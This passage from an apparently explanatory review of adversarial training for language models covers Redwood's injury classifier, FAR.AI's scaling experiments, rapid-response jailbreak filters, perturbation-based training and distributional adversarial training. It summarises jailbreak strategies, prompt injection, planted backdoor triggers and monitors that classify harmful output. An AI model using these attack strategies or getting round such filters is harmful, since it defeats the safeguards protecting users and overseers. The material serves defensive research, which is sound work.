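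However, all three models had learned to refuse before the experiment began. Mistral and Qwen ended only slightly safer than they had started, which suggests that the example mainly restored an old behaviour. An algorithm had also picked the example from 256 candidates, using the original model. The models kept their scores in mathematics, summarising and database queries, but those tasks don't measure over-refusal.

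### Redwood's injury classifier

A much larger set of corrections achieved far less when the model had to learn a new and complicated distinction. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to build a system that almost never makes one particular mistake.

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add another in which nobody was injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any in which it detected an injury. The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction, about a tenth of which included an injury.

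The classifier then faced three rounds of attacks. First, contractors wrote snippets by hand and could submit any that they thought contained an injury but the classifier scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 labelled snippets. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, adding 12,514 more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. They could click on any word to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. That round added 4,904 snippets. Across all three rounds, roughly 6,400 snippets actually contained injuries.

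After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier, replacing ordinary snippets with the new counterexamples so that the total stayed the same. After thousands of counterexamples, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure as they had with the original classifier. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The final classifier resisted most attacks designed for earlier versions. But attacks that beat the final version usually beat the earlier ones too, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones. On about 100,000 ordinary snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The cutoff was so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Because the original classifier missed so few injuries, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

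The team later said its first announcement had been too positive and gave several reasons for the limited gain. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, it accepted over 99% of the tool-assisted snippets kept out of training. The contractors were told to get the lowest score they could, so they wrote borderline cases, and the training data contained few obvious injuries. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to find a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of being injurious.

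The team had also updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks, so contractors could use the same trick repeatedly. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' snippets, without becoming more robust to other kinds. It thought better choices might have led to a better result, so it didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. One researcher thought 4,900 tool-assisted examples were too few for a model of this size, and expected much larger models to learn far more from each example.

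## Whether larger models learn more from each counterexample

If larger models learn more from each example, as one researcher expected after Redwood's experiment, the low sample efficiency of adversarial training might improve without anyone working on it. This argument has four premises:

1. A larger model needs fewer counterexamples to reach a given level of robustness.
2. Developers will keep training larger models.
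3. Developers run short of counterexamples before they run short of computation.
4. What a larger model learns from its counterexamples also protects it against attacks outside its training.

The second premise is plausible for the most capable models, but developers also sell small models because they are cheap to run, and the argument doesn't apply to those. The other three premises need evidence. For image classifiers, the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that relying on scale alone would take far too much compute. For language models, most of the evidence comes from one project at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

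### The FAR.AI experiments

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so they differed mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were much more capable, but their developer has disclosed less about their training.

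Six of the seven tasks were classification: whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. An attack on these tasks succeeded if the model classified the original input correctly and the attacked one incorrectly, so no one had to judge whether an answer was harmful. In the seventh task, the model had to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged its answers.

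All three attacks add a short string to the end of the input. One tries random strings. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to tune the string step by step. The third, BEAST, builds the string one token at a time without gradients.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest ordinary. The GCG search ran for 8 steps in early rounds and 64 by the end. They ran 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and 5 for the largest, to use similar amounts of computation on each model.

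### Size without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models were more robust on the harmlessness task but not on spam.

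For the project's first report, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), the researchers took copies of each model saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining and trained each on the same task. The random differences between copies could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The report's explanation is that training can end in many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, but only some of them resist attacks.

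Larger models did resist attacks more consistently on the task of refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen models in that test had already had safety training.

Three papers from 2026 give similarly mixed results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, jailbreaks succeeded in 30.8% of cases against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against one with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Readable Before Actionable* reports that prompt injections succeeded in 47.0% of cases against Qwen-2.5 7B and 42.5% against the 14B version, but 27.1% against Llama-3.1 8B. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. The middle size was generally the most robust, and one attack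 worked better the larger the model was.

Some evidence suggests that larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 pretrained models could learn a task from examples in a prompt that an attacker had altered. Among the models that could do the task at all, robustness generally rose with capacity, though there were exceptions, such as a 3B model that slightly outscored a 7B one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that breaking the largest of three Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest with GCG, and 2.8 times as much with another attack. The attack success rates were still similar across the models.

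### Fewer counterexamples, more computation

Model size has a much clearer effect with adversarial training. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the main paper, reports that on the spam task, a short GCG attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the Pythia models before adversarial training. After five rounds of training, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest.

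In the first report, researchers trained models to classify film reviews under a weak version of GCG, then tested them against a version that ran for three times as many steps. The larger models cut the attack success rate to 50% after 3 rounds, or 600 attacked examples. The smaller ones needed about 10 rounds, or 2,000 examples, to reach the same rate and then stopped improving, while the larger ones kept improving until the rate was below 20%.

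The larger models needed less than a third as many counterexamples, but each one took more computation to find and train on. The computation for a round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the larger model is ten times the size of the smaller one, its 3 rounds take about as much computation as 30 of the smaller model's rounds, and the smaller model needed only 10 to reach the same target. In both families, Howe and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient.

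The main experiment may overstate the difference in sample efficiency for two reasons. First, larger models often start out more robust. The paper reports that they keep this lead during adversarial training but don't extend it, so part of what looks like faster learning is a head start. Second, the attacks got stronger over the course of each model's training, which lasted only 5 rounds for the largest model but was planned to last 60 for the smallest. In the fifth round, the largest model trained on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps, so the larger model may have learned more per example partly because its examples were better. In the first report, every model trained for the same number of rounds against attacks of the same strength, and larger models still learned faster, but the largest had only about a billion parameters.

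The third premise is most plausible when people write the counterexamples, where Howe and colleagues think larger models have a profound advantage. When a program generates them, training a small model on many more attacks may take the least compute to reach a given level of robustness. A developer who needs a large model for its other abilities can't do this, but the extra compute may be acceptable. On film reviews, adversarial training that used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 2%, a bigger reduction than the researchers got from making the model about 1,500 times larger.

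### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

The fourth premise holds for some changes to the attack and fails for others. Here is what Howe and colleagues found when they changed the attack after training:

| Training attack | Test attack | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | All sizes improve at similar rates |
| GCG at the end of the input | BEAST at the end of the input | All sizes improve; size makes no difference |
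| GCG at the end of the input | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Larger models keep most of their robustness; some small ones stop improving |
| GCG at the end of the input | GCG at the start of the input | No size reliably improves |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models improve more, but only to a success rate just below 75% |

The third row is the best evidence that larger models learn something more general. A small model might learn to ignore the last ten tokens, which is useless once the string moves. A larger model seems to learn to ignore a string of junk in roughly that part of the input. This generalisation is limited, since the fourth row shows that moving the same kind of string to the start defeated the defence. The researchers ran that test only once for each model, because it takes a lot of compute, and only on the smaller Pythia models.

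The result for random strings changed between versions. In the first report, training on random strings helped only the larger models resist GCG, and the researchers suggested that these models had learned an abstract idea of defence. In the later experiments, the small models gained more, and the new explanation is that these models were using simple rules that even random strings could improve. Because the effect is so weak, neither explanation is secure.

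By the five tests described earlier, most of these changes are variants of one strategy. None resembles switching from junk strings to a past-tense question.

### What a doubling costs the attacker and the defender

Even if larger models learn more from each counterexample, attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues compared the two by plotting the computation spent on adversarial training against the computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If the curve is roughly straight, it corresponds to

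$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\,C_{\text{train}}^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope and $k$ sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the adversarial training forces the attacker to double its computation too. For every model size on the spam task, the slope was below 1, so the attacker can keep its success rate while adding computation more slowly than the defender.

The paper doesn't give the slopes as numbers, so this example assumes a slope of 0.5. If the defender doubles its training, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, times as much computation to keep its success rate at 2%. If the attacker doubles its computation as well, it has 1.41 times as much as it needs. In the paper's model of attacks, the odds of success grow as a power of the attacker's computation. If that power is 1, the odds also rise 1.41-fold and the success rate goes from 2% to about 2.8%, so the defender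 is worse off when both sides double their computation.

Nevertheless, Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually win. Their reason is that when the defender uses the same share of a model's pretraining compute for adversarial training, an attacker generally needs a larger share to break a larger model.

Suppose a developer moves to a model ten times larger and keeps adversarial training at the same share of pretraining compute. For the Pythia models, pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, so adversarial training now takes ten times as much compute. Each step of the attack also takes ten times as much, and the attack needs more steps against the larger model. If it needs twice as many, it takes 20 times as much compute in total. The attacker's compute therefore grows faster than the defender's as models get larger, even though extra adversarial training on any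 one model raises the defender's compute by a larger proportion than the attacker's.

The starting gap is very large, though. On the plot's axes, adversarial training takes between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, and an attack on one email takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used for adversarial training. If each tenfold increase in model size doubled the height of the line, closing the gap would take about 13 such increases. If each one raised it tenfold, it would take four, from about 7 billion parameters to 70 trillion. The defence could be worthwhile before the gap closes, since the defender trains once and the attacker may have to spend compute on every input. But how soon the defender gains the advantage depends almost entirely on how fast the lines rise, which can only be estimated from a few small models.

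The same researchers were less optimistic in a version from a few months earlier. With a target of 5%, the slope was below 1 on film reviews and about 1 for the smaller models on spam, but possibly lower for the larger ones. They concluded that adversarial training alone wouldn't be enough even at greater scales. Gleave (2024), the project's senior author, said in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the balance hardly changed with size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. Against attacks that differ from the training attacks, the slopes are even worse for the defender.

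### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers, the largest with 11.6 billion parameters. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on a much larger model or on one that reasons before it answers. A good follow-up would train several sizes of one model family on the same few hundred expert-written jailbreaks, then test each model on a strategy kept out of training.

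The results for junk strings may not carry over to other kinds of jailbreak. Gleave said after a talk that a model with good internal representations should be able to ignore junk strings, given enough adversarial training. Attacks that persuade a model to adopt a persona might work better on more capable models, because these models learn more of the accidental patterns in their data. Howe and colleagues also cite work in which filling the input with examples of bad behaviour succeeded more often against larger models that accept longer inputs.

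Repeated attempts seem to help an attacker less against stronger models. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker's chance of failing every time fell roughly exponentially with the number of attempts against a 3B Llama model, but more slowly, as a power of that number, against a stronger GPT model. For example, if the chance is 50% after some number of attempts, quadrupling that number cuts it to about 6% when it falls exponentially, but only to 25% when it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts. The two models differ in much more than size, so this comparison can't show that size is the reason.

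Differences between the leading models also suggest that size isn't the main factor. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave, describes a FAR.AI test of four of them against about 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, while many worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where each universal jailbreak cost under $300 to find. Grok and Gemini were much more robust on biology than on chemical or nuclear weapons. A model has the same number of parameters whatever the subject, so the difference between subjects must come from how its developer trained and protected it. The test did not include adaptive attacks, and a determined expert can still break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks.

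Gleave mostly believed for a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but now thinks defenders can have it against people who want detailed, extended help with something harmful. To give that kind of help, a model has to understand the harmful aim and work towards it for thousands of tokens, so a separate monitor has many chances to detect it. This reason has little to do with larger models learning more from each counterexample.

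## Making many training examples from one counterexample

Developers can use a program to turn one counterexample into many related training examples that represent a whole region of failures. This lets them get more out of each counterexample without waiting for larger models. In a similar approach, training image classifiers on generated images raised their robust accuracy by ten points without new photographs. For language models, researchers have written variants of observed attacks, altered the numbers inside the model to imitate attacks that nobody has written, and generated prompts that could plausibly lead to a given harmful answer.

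### Written variants of an observed attack

No defence has yet stopped every jailbreak, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose watching for new ones and blocking each whole family after seeing only a few examples. They tested this on six known attack strategies, and kept a variant of each out of training:

| Strategy the defence sees | Variant kept for the test |
|---|---|
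| A second model rewrites the request until it works | The same, with misspellings and translated words |
| A coding or table-filling task contains the request | A paragraph to complete contains the request |
| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The same, with an instruction on how to begin |
| Many examples of harmful answers fill the prompt | Even more examples |
| A conversation leads up to the request gradually | The same kind of conversation in encoded text |
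| The request is in a simple cipher or character code | The request is in Morse code |

The defender in this experiment is a filter, a separate model that reads each prompt before the chatbot does. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, to protect GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. Once a jailbreak has got through, the procedure has four steps:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, reads the jailbreak and summarises its strategy.
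2. The same model writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. It does this 1,000 times per strategy.
3. The filter trains for one pass on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from real ChatGPT users.
4. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

Without the last step, the filter could reduce the attack success rate simply by blocking more of everything.

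After the filter had trained on variants of one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the strategies it had seen and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. If an attack had worked on 48% of requests, a 240-fold cut would leave 0.2% and a 15-fold cut 3.2%. Both tests used harmful requests that were not in the training data. The system refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the harmless prompts in training and in the test came from the same collection, which the filter had probably never seen before this training. The refusal rate might therefore rise more on other kinds of harmless prompt.

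In another of Peng and colleagues' methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the variants to write text patterns (regular expressions) that match the attacks but not the harmless prompts. With one example per strategy, the patterns also cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the strategies those examples came from, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned filter did. This is probably because a pattern matches characters, so one that recognises a request written as a list of numbers won't match Morse code. A language model may already represent both as encoded text, so training it on one can change how it treats the other.

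But good representations don't seem to be enough. A simple classifier that used fixed embeddings from a small language model also did much worse on the unseen variants. Fine-tuning may have helped more because it can change how the filter represents a prompt, but Peng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Most of the benefit came from the variety of the prompts. When the filter trained only on the original jailbreaks, repeated to match the size of the varied training set, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over seen strategies and unseen variants. With 1,000 variants per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

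Using a better generator helped less: going from the weakest, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady. Copying a strategy from an example is probably easy enough for a small model. Peng and colleagues suggest the results were uneven partly because a more capable generator may also have stronger safety training, which makes it less willing to write attacks.

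Some of the variants were flawed. In one, the generator was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions, but it kept the original jailbreak's framing and wrote one for a device to warn a community of an emergency. The filter still trained on this prompt as an attack. Among thousands of other examples, a few mistakes like this did little visible damage, but a larger share could teach the filter to block harmless requests.

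### Perturbing the embeddings

Written variants of a known attack are not the worst possible inputs for the current model. Searching for the worst inputs is slow when they must be made of real words. R2D2, the open model that resisted tuned strings but not past-tense questions, trained on strings from such a search. Each update of a string took five steps, and each step ran the model on 512 candidates. With the gradient calculations, each update took 2,570 passes through the model.

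Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the strings with small changes to the embeddings. Because embeddings are lists of numbers, the gradient shows how to change all of them at once, and ten steps are enough. Each step uses one forward and one backward pass through the model, so an attack takes 20 passes. Their method is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Hu and colleagues later found to be weak against ordinary-language prompts.

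For each harmful request, the training data contains a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $y$. The search looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within a size limit, that makes $h$ most probable. The update then minimises

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')}_{\text{utility}}$$

where $x$ stands for the embeddings of the request, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the prompt and answer from an ordinary conversation. The away term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, the toward term raises that of the refusal, and the utility term keeps the model answering harmless requests.

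The away term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% has far less practical benefit than reducing it from 100% to 1%, but each lowers the loss by 4.6. In early experiments, the away term tended to dominate and some models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely removed the incentive to reduce the term below a cutoff.

A training run took 234,000 passes, about 700 times fewer than R2D2's 165.6 million. The paper's headline figure of 299-fold is for a variant that uses more computation but needs no ordinary conversations. The practical saving is smaller than the pass count suggests, because a processor can evaluate many candidate strings in parallel. In a later comparison of R2D2 with a related method, passes also fell more than 700-fold, but processor time fell only about 36-fold.

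On 40 harmful requests, CAT reduced the success rate of tuned strings against Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, but the rate for jailbreaks that a second model kept rewriting fell only from 90% to 77.5%. For Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, the rate fell from 70% to 5% for tuned strings and from 27.5% to 15% for rewritten jailbreaks. The perturbations were essential to this improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the more compute-intensive variant but left out the attack that produces the perturbations, the success rate of tuned strings changed by 2.5 points. With a single attack step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points.

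A perturbation can move a word's embedding towards that of a similar word, or to a point between several words. It can also push the model towards a harmful answer much as a tuned string does, which would explain why the training carries over to such strings. But it can't add a sentence or spread a request over several messages, because the number of tokens stays the same. A role-play or a past-tense question changes the text in a coordinated way, while the search follows the direction that most quickly makes the harmful answer more probable.

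A model trained on perturbed embeddings can also still learn to refuse requests because of their style. Most of the training requests were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered harmful requests phrased as "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the same style as the training requests, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. CAT models mostly did better, but CAT still reduced the share that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered from 97.5% to 65%.

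### Perturbing the hidden layers

A language model processes the embeddings in a series of layers, and its later layers represent more abstract features of the text. If a perturbation there can put the model in the state that an unknown attack would produce, developers could train against the attack without finding it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers before the perturbation, $f$, and those after it, $g$, and train with

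$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the standard objective of adversarial training, except that the attack changes the network's internal states instead of its input, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Many of the resulting states can't come from any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the attack can find failures that developers don't know how to trigger. But the model may also train on states that no user could cause.

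They tested the method on attacks kept out of training, including 18 kinds of image attack, and measured the area under a curve that plots robustness against ordinary accuracy. On images, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than standard adversarial training did. On the injury classification task from Redwood's project, with human-written attacks, it beat perturbing the embeddings by only 1.1%.

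Casper and colleagues planted triggers in Llama-2 7B and then trained the model on data that didn't contain them. Latent adversarial training removed the triggered behaviour better than perturbing embeddings did on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, both methods strengthened the behaviour instead.

Those attacks only tried to increase the model's error. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead chose perturbations that made a particular harmful answer more probable, as CAT does. They perturbed four layers spread through the network and combined this with embedding perturbations. Here are their results for Llama-3 8B:

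| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A second model keeps rewriting the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| A tuned string follows the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewritten requests. Adding perturbations reversed this, but the score on a general knowledge test dropped slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Since the training used both kinds of perturbation, the table can't show how much the hidden-layer perturbations contributed.

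The results on planted triggers are the best evidence that a perturbation can stand in for an attack nobody has found. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with such triggers to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model then scored how safe the answers were. With its trigger present, one model scored −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary training and 2.78 after training with perturbations. In another model, ordinary training made the hidden behaviour stronger. Training with perturbations improved all five, though one reached only about zero. The researchers still needed to know roughly what kind of behaviour to remove.

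*Sleeper Agents* had raised the worry that adversarial training only teaches a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. These results are encouraging on that point, but they don't extend to every unknown input. Hu and colleagues attacked the released Llama-3 model with generated ordinary-language prompts and still succeeded on 94% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had also bypassed the released model's defences by hand, with a request framed as a history question for school.

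*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) says the method is intended to find vulnerabilities without examples that trigger them. The 94% figure suggests that this works only for some vulnerabilities, probably because the perturbations start from the internal states that the training requests produce.

### Generating prompts from a harmful answer

Hu and colleagues distinguish optimisation error (missing the worst change to a training prompt) from approximation error (training on prompts that don't cover what people might ask). Perturbing embeddings or hidden layers reduces the optimisation error but leaves most of the approximation error.

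Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both. It starts from a harmful answer and generates prompts that might have led to it. To do this, it uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so the researchers can give it the answer and have it fill in the prompt. An ordinary language model isn't well suited to this because it writes from left to right and learns to predict answers from prompts.

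For each of 100 harmful requests, they took the beginning of an answer that complies and generated 1,000 prompts to precede it. They ran each prompt on the model they wanted to defend, scored how harmful its response was, and kept the 16 most effective prompts. This left 1,600 prompts for training. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid h)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,h,y)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

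where $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid h)$ is the distribution of generated prompts for the harmful answer $h$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the sum of CAT's away and toward terms. The averages over $h$ and $x$ address the approximation error, and the maximum over $\delta$ addresses the optimisation error. $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes to the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

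Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how misleading the generated prompts can be:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss on the prompts that would really lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average on generated prompts. The loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. For each harmful answer, the distance between the real and generated prompts is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The average of this distance over harmful answers is $\varepsilon$.

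Suppose the loss is −1 when the model is perfectly safe and 1 when it fails completely, so $M=1$. Suppose 5% of the real prompts are in the past tense, and the generator never writes in the past tense but otherwise matches the real prompts. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the average losses on the real and generated prompts can differ by at most 0.1. A model with an average loss of −1 on the generated prompts therefore has an average loss of at most −0.9 on the real ones.

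A model would get that score if it failed on every past-tense prompt and no others. An attacker who knows this can use only past-tense prompts and succeed every time. The bound is therefore more informative about how a model does on typical prompts than about whether an attacker can find a gap. Also, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for real prompts, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts gives a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

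Hu and colleagues counted a harmful request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded on it. On Llama-3 8B, the attacks broke 36% of requests with DAT, 88% with CAT, and 77% with a method that trains on both tuned strings and embedding perturbations. On Qwen-2.5 14B, the figures were 18%, 93% and 75%. Most of the difference comes from the generated ordinary-language prompts, a kind of attack that only DAT had trained on.

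DAT also made the Qwen model less helpful. Its compliance rate on the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% after CAT, and its score on easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

The number and the quality of the prompts both mattered. In separate tests on Llama-3 8B, Hu and colleagues varied which generated prompts they used for training:

| Training prompts per harmful request | Success rate of generated prompts |
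|---|---|
| The most effective one | 54% |
| The 16 most effective | 22% |
| The 16 least effective | 61% |

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned more from one effective prompt than from 16 ineffective ones. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that adding variants helps more than improving the generator. Peng and colleagues compared generators of different sizes, and a larger generator doesn't necessarily write much better attacks. Hu and colleagues compared the best and worst of 1,000 prompts, and most of the worst ones probably didn't work even before training, so the model had little to learn from them.

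Whether DAT is sample-efficient depends on what counts as a counterexample. The unprotected model failed on 98% of requests. If each of the 100 harmful requests counts as one counterexample, using 16 prompts per request instead of one raises the gain from 0.44 to 0.76 percentage points per counterexample. If each generated prompt counts as one, the same change lowers the gain from 0.44 to about 0.05. The method uses each known harmful request more efficiently, but it requires generating 100,000 prompts and testing each one on the model.

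### What the generator leaves out

Peng and colleagues instructed their generator to follow the strategy of the original jailbreak. Generating more examples therefore adds topics and wordings, but probably not new strategies. A thousand variants of a request in cipher, for instance, probably won't include a gradual conversation, so someone has to supply one for the filter to learn about that strategy.

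DAT doesn't copy an observed attack, so its prompts can vary more. Hu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between its prompts' embeddings was 0.178 (1 means the same direction), lower than for two other attack methods. They also found that its prompts worked on other models much more often than tuned strings did, which suggests that the prompts exploit weaknesses many models share.

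The method's coverage depends on what the diffusion model learned from its training text. If that text contained little of some language, the model will rarely generate prompts in it, and the defender may be weak in that language for the same reason. The training examples were also at most 128 tokens long, which is too short for a long conversation. Past-tense and translated requests helped motivate the method, but neither is among the five attacks in its evaluation.

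These methods also suit jailbreaks better than prompt injections, because every generated injection needs its own correct response. The procedure Shi and colleagues used for Gemini can supply these responses, but each example then needs at least one more model run and a check.

Peng and colleagues tested their filter only on static attacks and warn that someone who knows how the defence generates variants could design an attack to exploit it.

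### Noticing the first failure

A company can't generate variants of a jailbreak that it hasn't noticed. If it takes ten days to notice a new jailbreak and two to retrain the filter, instant retraining would shorten the exposure only from twelve days to ten. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can identify harmful answers after the chatbot has given them. They expect rapid response to work best when a single failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs to use the jailbreak for a long time.

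Anthropic adopted the method for the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 against misuse for biological weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a plan to have a language model write many attacks similar to each new jailbreak, train a filter on them, and strengthen the defence within days to weeks. The company judges that a model could contribute to such weapons mostly through repeated help over a long period. Rapid response therefore suits this threat much better than it suits prompt injection, where an assistant can leak a confidential email in one step.

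Anthropic finds the jailbreaks by paying outside testers who report them and by working with firms that watch public forums and black markets. It also runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations, where speed matters less. These catch some failures that the live filters miss, but they can't undo the harm from an answer that a user has already read.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the earlier generation of Anthropic's filters added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited where the company could use them. A developer who retrains a filter for each new jailbreak therefore has to check the refusal rate each time, because small increases could add up.

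Developers can also look for failures before attackers find them. In December 2025, OpenAI released a new adversarially trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injections. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

*DARWIN* (2026) combines the search and the filter in one system. One model keeps developing new attacks, and the filter keeps training on them. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any of the compared filters with fixed training data. That figure doesn't count harmless prompts that the filter blocks by mistake. A developer using such a system no longer has to wait for someone to report a jailbreak if the attacking model can find it.

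## Online adversarial training and attack generation at scale

An attacking model can also adapt as training changes the defender, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. Suppose 1,000 attacks each succeed half the time at first. Once training has cut their success rate to 1%, nearly every attempt ends the same way, so the defender has little left to learn from them, even if thousands of other attacks still work.

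Online adversarial training generates new attacks against the current version of the defender. Researchers have trained image classifiers this way from the start, because the search for an attack takes only a few steps and can be repeated after every update. Finding an attack on a language model is slower, and developers may update the model only rarely while they search, as Redwood did with its injury classifier.

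Online training aims attacks at the model as it improves, but it often also gives the defender more examples, which would help even if each one were no more useful than an attack on a fixed model. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to compare training on attacks against a fixed model with training on the same number of attacks against a model that keeps improving.

### Twenty rounds of human attackers

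Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran this comparison with people as the attackers. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. For example, a passage about sound implies that a drumhead and piano strings both vibrate, but not that a piano makes sound because its keys vibrate. Paid workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs under one of three conditions:

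- They saw no model.
- They saw the answers of a model that never changed.
- They saw the answers of a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the statements written against it so far.

Workers who saw a model earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it, if other workers agreed on the right answer. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds.

The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's statements. They tested each resulting model on about 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. People scored 93.2% on this test. For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy, but their benefit soon levelled off. By round 20, training on the statements written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training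 on the ordinary ones.

The researchers also used the statements to train a second model, which no worker had tried to fool. It started at 69.1%, so one can calculate its gain per statement:

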